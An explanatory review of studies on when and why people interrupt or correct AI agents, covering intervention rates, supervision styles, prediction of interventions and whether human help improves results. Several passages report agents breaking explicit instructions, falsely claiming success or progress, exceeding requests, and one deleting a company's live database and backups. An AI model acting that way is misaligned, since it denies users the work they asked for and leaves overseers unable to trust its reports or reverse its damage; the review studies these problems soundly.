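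People may still need to interrupt an agent even when they approve each of its actions. Wu and colleagues found that 64% of developers said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Someone who approves a command without reading it may have to interrupt it a few seconds later.

These findings depend on what developers remember and are willing to report. The researchers also rejected 251 of the 583 submissions because the respondents had finished too quickly.

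*Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* presents CowCorpus, a collection of 400 web tasks that 20 people carried out with an agent. Participants stepped in when the agent made a mistake, got stuck, repeated useless actions or ignored a requirement, such as a price limit. They also stepped in when its actions reminded them of a preference they had left out, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy. Some took over to deal with complicated menus and captchas, or to prevent a mistake they had seen before.

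That list doesn't include delay as a separate reason, although the agent was slow. On the tasks that everyone did, the agent's steps took an average of 93 seconds, compared with 24 for the user's. Participants were neutral about whether the agent had saved them time (4.05 out of 7). The researchers don't give the share of interventions for each reason, so it is unclear how often people intervened because the agent was stuck.

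Hua and colleagues expected people to interrupt agents when a step was slow or a proposal was unwelcome. Unwelcome proposals seem to be the more common trigger. In Anthropic's data, missing context and corrections account for nearly twice as many interruptions as the whole category that includes slowness.

### Corrections after the turn

People correct agents far more often after a turn than during it. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to the agent's work after about 46% of turns, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted. When a turn lasts 20 seconds, it may be easier to let the agent finish and then reply.

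The interruption rate is more reliable than the objection figure because Claude Code marks interruptions in its log. To identify objections, the researchers used a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, to classify messages in the conversations. Its labels matched those of human judges on 79 of 100 messages.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the objections in more detail. They used GPT-5.4 to search 20,574 coding sessions for episodes in which a problem led a developer to correct the agent or complain about it, and found 16,118. About a quarter of the sessions came from an early version of SWE-chat, so the two studies are not fully independent. The table shows what went wrong. The percentages add up to more than 100 because one episode could involve several problems.

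| Problem | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| The agent broke an explicit instruction | 38% |
| It misread what the developer wanted | 27% |
| It misreported its own work, for example by claiming success too early | 23% |
| It wrote faulty code | 18% |
| It misunderstood the project or the cause of a fault | 12% |
| It went beyond the request | 10% |
| It ran a command or tool incorrectly | 3% |

The table omits slowness because the researchers looked only for conflicts with the developer's instructions or intentions. They would not count 20 minutes of unnecessary searching as a problem if the agent then did the right thing. The table therefore helps explain what people correct, but not how much delay bothers them.

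The logs show a resolution for only 1,504 of the episodes. In 91.5% of these, the agent fixed the problem after the developer objected. The developer took over in 5.5%, and the agent corrected itself in 3.0%. Tang and colleagues counted a problem only if the developer objected to it, so they left out mistakes that an agent fixed before anyone complained. This method makes a low rate of self-correction likely, so the 3.0% is weak evidence that agents rarely notice their own mistakes. Fixes that followed an objection make up only about 8.5% of all the episodes, because most conversations don't show how the problem ended.

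Most of the problems wasted developers' effort and reduced their trust in the agent but didn't damage anything. Only 11 of the 16,118 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse, such as when an agent rewrote a project's history and deleted unsaved work. Developers were most likely to take over when an agent had done more than they asked, probably because clicking "undo" is easier than describing which changes to remove.

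Problems per user message fell between February 2025 and April 2026, but a growing share of them involved agents breaking instructions or falsely reporting their progress. False progress reports make it harder for users to decide when to interrupt.

### Four styles of intervention

CowCorpus also shows how differently people supervise the same agent. Each participant did ten tasks chosen by the researchers, such as finding a round trip from Phoenix to Miami for no more than $2,000, and ten of their own. The agent, a browser extension running on the old model GPT-4o, highlighted each action before taking it, and the user could let it proceed, pause it or take over.

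On the set tasks, the agent took an average of 7.1 steps and the user 1.6. On the tasks people chose themselves, the averages were 6.1 and 0.9. (The paper also gives a total of 1,476 human steps, which would be about 3.7 per task and doesn't fit these averages.)

The researchers compared participants on how often they intervened, how much of the work they did by hand, how late they stepped in and how often they returned control to the agent. An algorithm then sorted them into four groups.

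| Style | How often they step in | When | Whether they return control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | Seldom | Late | Seldom |
| Hands-on | Often | Fairly late | Sometimes |
| Hands-off | Almost never | – | – |
| Collaborative | When they see a need | Earlier | Usually |

A stop button alone would suit the takeover group, while the collaborative group needs a quick way to correct one step and let the agent continue. But the groups are tentative, because the researchers set the algorithm to find four and, with only 20 people, each group averages five. Their measure of returning control is also flawed, because it counts a user who does the last step of a task by hand as keeping control, even though there was nothing left to hand back.

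The survey gives stronger evidence that supervision of agents depends on the developer. Wu and colleagues asked developers how independently they let agents work on 11 activities, such as planning and testing. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in the answers, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities. The remaining 70% includes measurement error and variation in each developer's answers from one activity to another.

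### Predicting an intervention

If an agent could predict when its user was about to step in, it could pause and ask first. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* tests this by training models on CowCorpus to predict, before each action, whether the user will intervene. The models receive the earlier steps, a screenshot, a text description of the page and the agent's proposed action. The researchers left out the hands-off group, which had no interventions to learn from.

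Interventions are rare, so accuracy is a poor measure of how well a model predicts them. A program that never predicts an intervention is right on 85.3% of the 251 test steps. The best of the trained models, a version of Google's Gemma with 27 billion parameters, was also right on 85.3%. The published figures imply that it predicted 16 interventions, 8 of them correctly, and missed 29 of the 37 that occurred.

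The paper reports that training improved prediction by 61.4–63.4%, meaning percentage points of accuracy. Before training, the models were far less accurate than a program that never predicts an intervention. Untrained Gemma predicted an intervention at almost every step, and its accuracy rose from 23.9% to 85.3% mainly because it stopped doing so.

The researchers therefore also scored the timing of the predictions. For each real intervention, the score is

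PTS = σ(*c* − Σ 0.2*d*ᵢ²) / σ(1), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + *e*^(−*x*)).

Here *c* is 1 if the model predicts an intervention at the right step and 0 if it doesn't. Each earlier false alarm *i* is *d*ᵢ steps too soon. A correct prediction with no false alarms scores 1. A single false alarm lowers the score to 0.94 if it is one step too soon and to 0.02 if it is five steps too soon.

The formula as printed would give a score of 0.68 to a model that never predicts an intervention. The paper gives such a model 0, so the actual calculation must also have included a rule for missed interventions. Gemma scored 0.303 after training, barely above the 0.293 for Claude 4 Sonnet, an old model with no training on this task. Always predicting an intervention scored 0.151.

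The researchers then built a prediction model into the browser agent, which asked for help only when the model predicted that the user would step in. Users rated this version 36.8% higher on average than the earlier one across six questions, including whether the agent matched their preferences and saved them time. This is weak evidence that the predictions helped, because the researchers didn't randomly assign people to the two versions. Only 4 of the original 20 participants returned, and the other 12 people in the new test had never used the earlier version.

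Even if the improvement is real, users may have liked the new version because it asked less often, not because it asked at the right moments. A fair test would include an agent that asked as often as the new version but at random times.

### People who don't appear in the logs

A low interruption rate can mean that the agent is doing well or that nobody is watching. A turn that the user watched and approved of looks the same in a log as one that ran while the user was out of the room, because both finish without an interruption. Most of the people Pu and colleagues interviewed sometimes watched the agent and sometimes turned to other work.

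Some users stop an agent and never return to the task. The SWE-chat data leave out sessions in which the developer discarded all of the agent's work, because those logs never reach the public project. The researchers estimated that their average success rating would fall from 73.2 to 58.6 out of 100 if the missing sessions made up 20% of the total and all scored zero. The study by Tang and colleagues similarly misses developers who fix a mistake themselves without mentioning it to the agent.

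People who know little about the subject of their task seem especially likely to give up. Anthropic found that when sessions ran into trouble, such as an error or a failed test, novices abandoned 19% of theirs without the agent having written any code, compared with 5–7% for everyone else. Counting interruptions could make these novices look content, because closing a session after a failed turn isn't an interruption.

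The logs probably undercount frustration with slow agents more than frustration with wrong actions, because people who are tired of waiting can open another tab and leave the agent running. Seeing an agent edit the wrong file gives them a reason to stop it at once.

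## Whether intervention improves the result

Researchers can't tell from a log alone whether interrupting an agent helped. Even if the task succeeded afterward, the agent might have recovered by itself. To measure the effect of interruption, they have to run the same tasks with and without it.

### What a fair comparison includes

Like an automatic restart, an intervention can rescue a failing run or spoil one that was going well. Suppose an agent working alone succeeds on a share *a* of its tasks. If stepping in rescues a share *r* of the runs that would have failed and spoils a share *h* of those that would have succeeded, the success rate changes by

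(1 − *a*)*r* − *ah*.

Suppose half of an agent's runs would succeed without intervention, and that intervening rescues 30% of the runs that would have failed but spoils 10% of those that would have succeeded. The success rate then rises by 15 − 5 = 10 percentage points. A study that follows up only the failures would find the 30% and miss the 10%.

The rescue rate can also mislead if the agent gets an extra attempt. In *UpBench* (2025), three agents attempted real jobs, people gave them feedback, and the agents tried again. The second attempt rescued 18–23% of the jobs that had failed. But the agents never got a second attempt without feedback, so some of the rescued jobs might have succeeded on a retry anyway.

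A fair comparison also counts the user's time. In *Code with Me or for Me?* (Chen, Talwalkar and colleagues, 2025), 20 students worked on programming tasks with GitHub Copilot, which suggested code but left them to run it, and with OpenHands, an agent that ran the code itself. They solved 25% of the tasks with Copilot and 60% with OpenHands. A correct solution took an average of 25.1 minutes of their time with Copilot and 12.5 minutes with OpenHands, but the OpenHands average was 27.9 minutes when it included the time the agent spent working.

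Whether the agent saved time depends on what the students did while it worked, because time spent watching for mistakes can't be used for other work. The times are also rough because they cover only correct solutions, about 5 with Copilot and 12 with the agent. The study compares two tools, so it doesn't show whether stepping in helped.

Working with AI can take longer overall than working without it. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, a 2026 review, cites a randomised trial in which 16 experienced developers were 19% slower on projects they knew well when they could use early-2025 AI tools.

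### A simulated user who knows more

*Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes a browser agent designed around human help. Before it starts, the agent lists its planned steps in ordinary language, which the user can edit and must accept. While it runs, the user can pause it, send it a message or use its browser directly. The agent can also ask for help, but it is instructed to try everything else first.

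The design was tested on 162 questions from GAIA, a benchmark whose questions can require browsing, reading files and writing code. In one question, the agent must work out what check digit a number from a plant database would have if it were an ISBN. The agent ran on GPT-4o, and a second language model played the user. This simulated user commented on the plan, replied when the agent asked for help, and gave the final answer if the agent didn't produce one.

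One version of the user ran on o4-mini, a stronger model than the agent's. The other ran on GPT-4o, the same model as the agent, but had extra information about each question, including a solution plan written by a person.

| Who helped | Questions answered correctly | Questions on which the agent asked for help | Requests per question, when it asked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 30.3% | – | – |
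| Stronger model | 42.6% | 4.3% | 1.7 |
| Same model with extra information | 51.9% | 10% | 1.1 |

Extra information helped more than extra ability, but not all of the gain of 21.6 percentage points came from guiding the agent. The informed user, rather than the agent, gave the final answer on 18% of the questions. Those questions could account for most of the gain, because the human-written plans often contained the answer. The simulated user also revealed the answer in 6% of the tasks that the agent did answer.

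The agent might have done as well by running on the stronger model itself. On a separate set of GAIA questions, Magentic-UI running on o4-mini scored 42.5% with no user, close to the 42.6% with the stronger model's help. The question sets differ, so the match may be a coincidence, but a helper whose only advantage is being more capable may add little to a better agent.

Mozannar and colleagues describe their results as a lower bound on the value of human feedback, because real users can step in at any time, not only when the agent asks. But real users also make mistakes and need time to understand the problem. The simulation didn't measure either, so the benefit for real users could be smaller.

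### Sharing the steps with a person

In *CowPilot*, Ou, Huq and colleagues (2025) tested human intervention in a browser agent. The agent shows its next action for up to five seconds, then carries it out unless the user objects. The user can also pause the agent, do some steps by hand and let it resume. The agent then sees what the user did.

The test had 27 tasks on copies of common websites. The table gives the averages per task.

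| Who did the task | Success | Agent's steps | Person's steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone | 89% | – | 9.9 |
| GPT-4o alone | 48% | 5.5 | – |
| Person with GPT-4o | 95% | 6.4 | 1.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B alone | 4% | 7.0 | – |
| Person with Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 4.8 | 4.2 |

When a person worked with a GPT-4o agent, the person took 15.2% of the steps, and the success rate was nearly double that of the agent alone. People mostly stepped in when the agent repeated an invalid action or clicked on something obviously wrong. The agent took the last step in only 52% of tasks, so people must have finished most of the others themselves instead of handing them back.

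With the much weaker Llama model, the pair did worse than the person alone. The person still took fewer steps, 4.2 instead of 9.9, but shared the task with an agent that almost always failed on its own.

These results are promising but weak. The users were three of the researchers, who knew the system far better than most people would. The pair's lead over the person alone, 95% to 89%, is fewer than two tasks out of 27. The study also measured steps rather than minutes. If every proposed action stayed on the screen for the full five seconds, the person working with GPT-4o would have spent about half a minute per task on the pauses alone.

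### Editing the plan or checking the actions

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) reports a larger experiment that separates user involvement in planning from user involvement in execution. The researchers randomly assigned 248 people to four groups. One group let the agent plan and act alone, one could edit its plan, one checked each action, and one did both. All groups used an agent running on GPT-3.5-turbo for the same six everyday tasks in a simulated environment.

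The agent's initial plan was flawed for three tasks and right for the other three. The table shows how often the agent reached a correct result in each group.

| Task | Initial plan | No involvement | Checked actions | Edited plan | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Pay a credit card bill | Flawed | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
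| Set and change alarms | Right | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights | Right | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Right | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 53% | 47% | 56% |

Averaged across the groups, the chance to edit the plan lowered accuracy by about 2 points, while checking actions raised it by about 4. Neither overall difference is statistically significant. The effects on particular tasks are clearer, with accuracy rising on some and falling on others.

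In the currency task, the plan put two transactions into one step, and the agent carried out only one of them. People who could edit the plan sometimes split the step. Those who could only check the actions could not add the missing transaction, so none of them succeeded.

The plan for the trip to Japan was fine, but the agent often chose an itinerary that didn't fit the request. Editing the plan couldn't prevent this. Accuracy rose from 6% to 23% when people checked the agent's actions, though most who saw the wrong choice still allowed it.

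Editing did the most harm to the alarm task, where the agent alone was right 95% of the time. All three correct plans started with the top quality score of 5, but their average scores fell to between 4.3 and 4.8 after editing, as some people replaced a right plan with a worse one.

When He and colleagues asked people whether an agent's plan would lead to a correct result, only 3–27% of them, depending on the group and task, correctly distrusted the flawed plans. The plans were neatly organised and covered most of each request, which may have made them look reliable.

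Planning increased mental demand and frustration, and people who took part in a stage were less confident about that stage than those who left everything to the agent. Participants who took part in both stages took so much longer that the researchers paid them for an extra ten minutes, but their average accuracy was only two points higher than that of participants with no involvement.

The model is so old that the success rates are weak evidence about current agents. Participants also had to review the agent's work at set points, whereas users can normally choose when to step in. But a stronger agent would produce correct plans more often, and correct plans were the ones that people's edits made worse.

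### Developers working on real problems

For *Sharp Tools* (2025), Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues watched 19 Microsoft developers use Cursor, a coding tool with a built-in agent, on 33 open issues in projects they had worked on before. The agent ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, another old model. Work on four issues ended for outside reasons, such as a developer deciding that the reported problem wasn't valid. The developers were satisfied with the solution to 16 of the other 29.

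The more they contributed, the better the results tended to be:

- Developers who gave the agent one part of the problem at a time solved 83% of their issues. Those who handed over the whole issue at once solved 38%.
- When developers told the agent something they knew about the project that wasn't in the issue or its surroundings, they solved 14 of 22 issues. Without such information, they solved 2 of 7.
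- When developers wrote some of the code themselves, they solved 11 of 14 issues, compared with 5 of 15 when they wrote none.

Testing or debugging by hand made no such difference. Developers who did it solved 10 of 19 issues, and those who didn't solved 6 of 10.

The study had no group that left the agent alone, so it can't show that the developers' contributions caused the better results. People may have divided up the issues they already understood, or written code when the solution was nearly finished. The samples are also small, and Kumar and colleagues warn against generalising from them.

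Developers followed the agent live after 84% of their prompts but stopped it early after only 11%. They usually let it finish and then asked for changes. They stopped it 39% of the time when it took more than three actions and 9% of the time otherwise. The study doesn't report whether developers later solved the issues on which they had stopped the agent.

Working at the same time as the agent could also cause trouble. One developer edited the code while the agent was running, and the agent duplicated part of the fix. In *Kolab* (2026), a collection of screen recordings of professionals working with agents, people were also less satisfied with the collaboration when they and the agent did more at the same time. This is a correlation, so people may also have worked in parallel because things were already going badly.

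### Comparing the pair with its better half

Helping an agent may improve its work but still be a poor use of time if the person would have done better alone. The person's help may also make the agent's work worse. Researchers studied both possibilities before agents became common, mainly with systems that made a recommendation and let a person decide.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. People working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better.

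A person and an AI working together outperformed the person alone by 0.46 standard deviations when the person was better at the task, but did worse than the AI alone by 0.54 standard deviations when the AI was better. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to overrule the AI.

One experiment used the same design for several tasks. At recognising birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. At detecting fake hotel reviews, the AI was again right 73% of the time, but people were right only 55% of the time, and together they reached 69%, which was worse than the AI alone.

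The same pattern holds for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and combine 1,955 results from 420 papers. People working with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two did better alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 171 results, because most experiments didn't test the AI alone. The AI agents that collected the data may also have made mistakes that the researchers' small checks missed.

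Results were better when the person and the AI did different parts of the task. In a commercial service called Tendem, an agent does the routine steps and paid experts review its work at set points. *Tendem* (2026) reports that 74.5% of the service's results on 94 tasks were good and that the median task took 53% less time than with freelancers. It also reports that the service produced better work than AI alone, and did so faster. The company chose the tasks and ran the test itself, and the test can't isolate the effect of the experts' interventions.

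People may also get better at stepping in if they learn how their decisions turn out. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the experiments from the 2024 study and found that only 10 of the 74 papers included conditions in which participants were told the right answers. With this feedback, people and AI together scored 0.12 standard deviations above the better of the two working alone, compared with 0.17 below without it. The evidence is tentative because neither figure differs reliably from zero and no experiment randomly varied the feedback.

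People who interrupt an agent rarely find out whether it was about to succeed. A user who stops flight searches too early, for example, could keep doing so for months without realising it.

### When stepping in helps

These results suggest that an intervention helps only when the user has information the agent lacks, the user acts before the error does damage, the instruction is correct, and the agent can use it. If each condition held 80% of the time, independently of the others, all four would hold 41% of the time.

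Useful knowledge is often something the agent can't look up, such as an unstated preference or a project's unwritten conventions. Magentic-UI's simulated user did best when it had information that the agent lacked. A user with only a general feeling that the agent is wrong may be like the people judging hotel reviews, who would have done better to leave the AI's answers alone.

How early the user has to act varies widely. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites a Cursor agent that deleted a company's live database and its backups in about nine seconds. Nobody could have read the trace and stopped the agent in that time, so only a restriction or a request for approval would have helped.

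With slower failures, the user can wait to see whether the agent recovers. *Requesting Expert Reasoning* (2026) tested how many times an agent crafting objects should fail before it asks a person for help. When making a wooden sword, the agent could fail five times before asking and still finish every time. When making a stone pickaxe, which takes more steps, its success rate fell sharply if it waited for more than three failures. Asking after three failures instead of one cut the person's share of the work from nearly 30% to 10%. The best time to step in therefore depends on how hard the task is, which the user may not know in advance.

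A wrong correction can do more harm than no correction, especially if the agent accepts it without question. One developer in the Cursor study complained that the agent would revert a change as soon as someone said it was wrong. Another avoided this by asking questions, such as whether a change had any negative consequences, instead of giving instructions. The agent then reconsidered its work and found related problems the developer hadn't known about.

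Users can also fail to correct an agent because they believe it. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*, radiologists' accuracy fell from roughly 80% to between 20% and 45% when a supposed AI gave them wrong readings of mammograms, even though they had the knowledge to overrule it.

A correct instruction doesn't help if the agent can't carry it out. In the plan-editing experiment, GPT-3.5-turbo produced the right result only about two-thirds of the time even with a top-quality plan. *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?* (2025) describes an agent that couldn't extract data from pictures of bills until the researchers showed it how a person did the job, one bill at a time. On another task, the same kind of example made no difference, probably because the agent's difficulty was in navigating the files, not in working out the procedure.

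Newer models still have trouble with interruptions. In *DeskCraft* (2026), GPT-5.4 and Kimi K2.6 did office and design work on a simulated desktop. Both succeeded more often when the user gave them specific feedback than when the user interrupted them mid-task. The tasks in the two groups differed, so the interruptions may not have caused the whole gap. The agents did worst when the request lacked necessary information, because they usually guessed instead of asking for it.

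An agent's success rate does not measure how well it takes corrections. *RealCLI* (2026) compared 33 configurations of command-line agents and found that agents with similar success rates could differ in how they collaborated with a user. A buyer who looks only at benchmark scores could choose an agent that works well alone but is hard to redirect.

### Why the benefit may shrink

An intervention policy that always rescues 30% of failing runs and spoils 5% of successful ones would help less as agents improve, because fewer runs would need rescuing and more would be at risk of being spoiled.

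| Agent's success rate alone | Gain from rescued runs | Loss from spoiled runs | Overall change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 21 points | 1.5 points | +19.5 points |
| 60% | 12 points | 3 points | +9 points |
| 90% | 3 points | 4.5 points | −1.5 points |

Intervention stops improving the overall result when the agent succeeds about 86% of the time. A user who ruins fewer of the runs that would have succeeded can still help a better agent, but has to be more selective as the agent improves.

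Watching also becomes less worthwhile as agents fail less often, which may be one reason Anthropic's own staff intervened less as Claude Code improved. If each run takes 10 minutes and 40% of runs fail, someone watching every run sees one failure per 25 minutes on average. If only 10% fail, they see one per 100 minutes. Checking the finished work may then be a better use of time, unless a mistake would be hard to reverse.

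The remaining failures may also be harder to catch if fewer are obvious repetitions and more are plausible errors, such as a budget that uses the wrong exchange rate.

Interventions could remain useful for other reasons. Stronger models may use corrections better, as Claude Opus 4.5 did in InterruptBench. People also give better agents harder tasks, which raises the failure rate again. And a more capable agent still needs to be told that a traveller would rather pay more than leave at 6 a.m.

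### Interrupting because an agent is slow

None of these studies isolates interruptions people made because an agent was slow. The closest evidence comes from the 12 people who ran three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. Slowness was their main complaint, and eight of them took over from the agent partly because of it. But Mozannar and colleagues didn't measure whether taking over made those tasks faster or more successful.

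A long run can be a sign that the agent will fail. On WebVoyager, a set of tasks on real websites, Magentic-UI's successful runs took a median of 114 seconds and its unsuccessful ones 237. An interruption late in a run is therefore more likely to stop one that would have failed anyway. The user may not be able to save it, though, because hard tasks tend to take longer and a person may find them hard too. These times also exclude gaps of more than five minutes, the delays most likely to make someone interrupt.

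Users can sometimes infer from a delay that something has gone wrong. One developer in the Cursor study saw that software tests were taking unusually long and knew from experience that they were failing. The agent lacked that experience and kept waiting. The developer could have stopped it and explained, but instead worked on the problem by hand until the agent detected the failure. Nobody knows whether interrupting the agent would have been faster.

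A direct test would randomly choose which users can interrupt slow steps and which must wait. It would have to include both slow and stalled steps and count the time users spend typing a step by hand.
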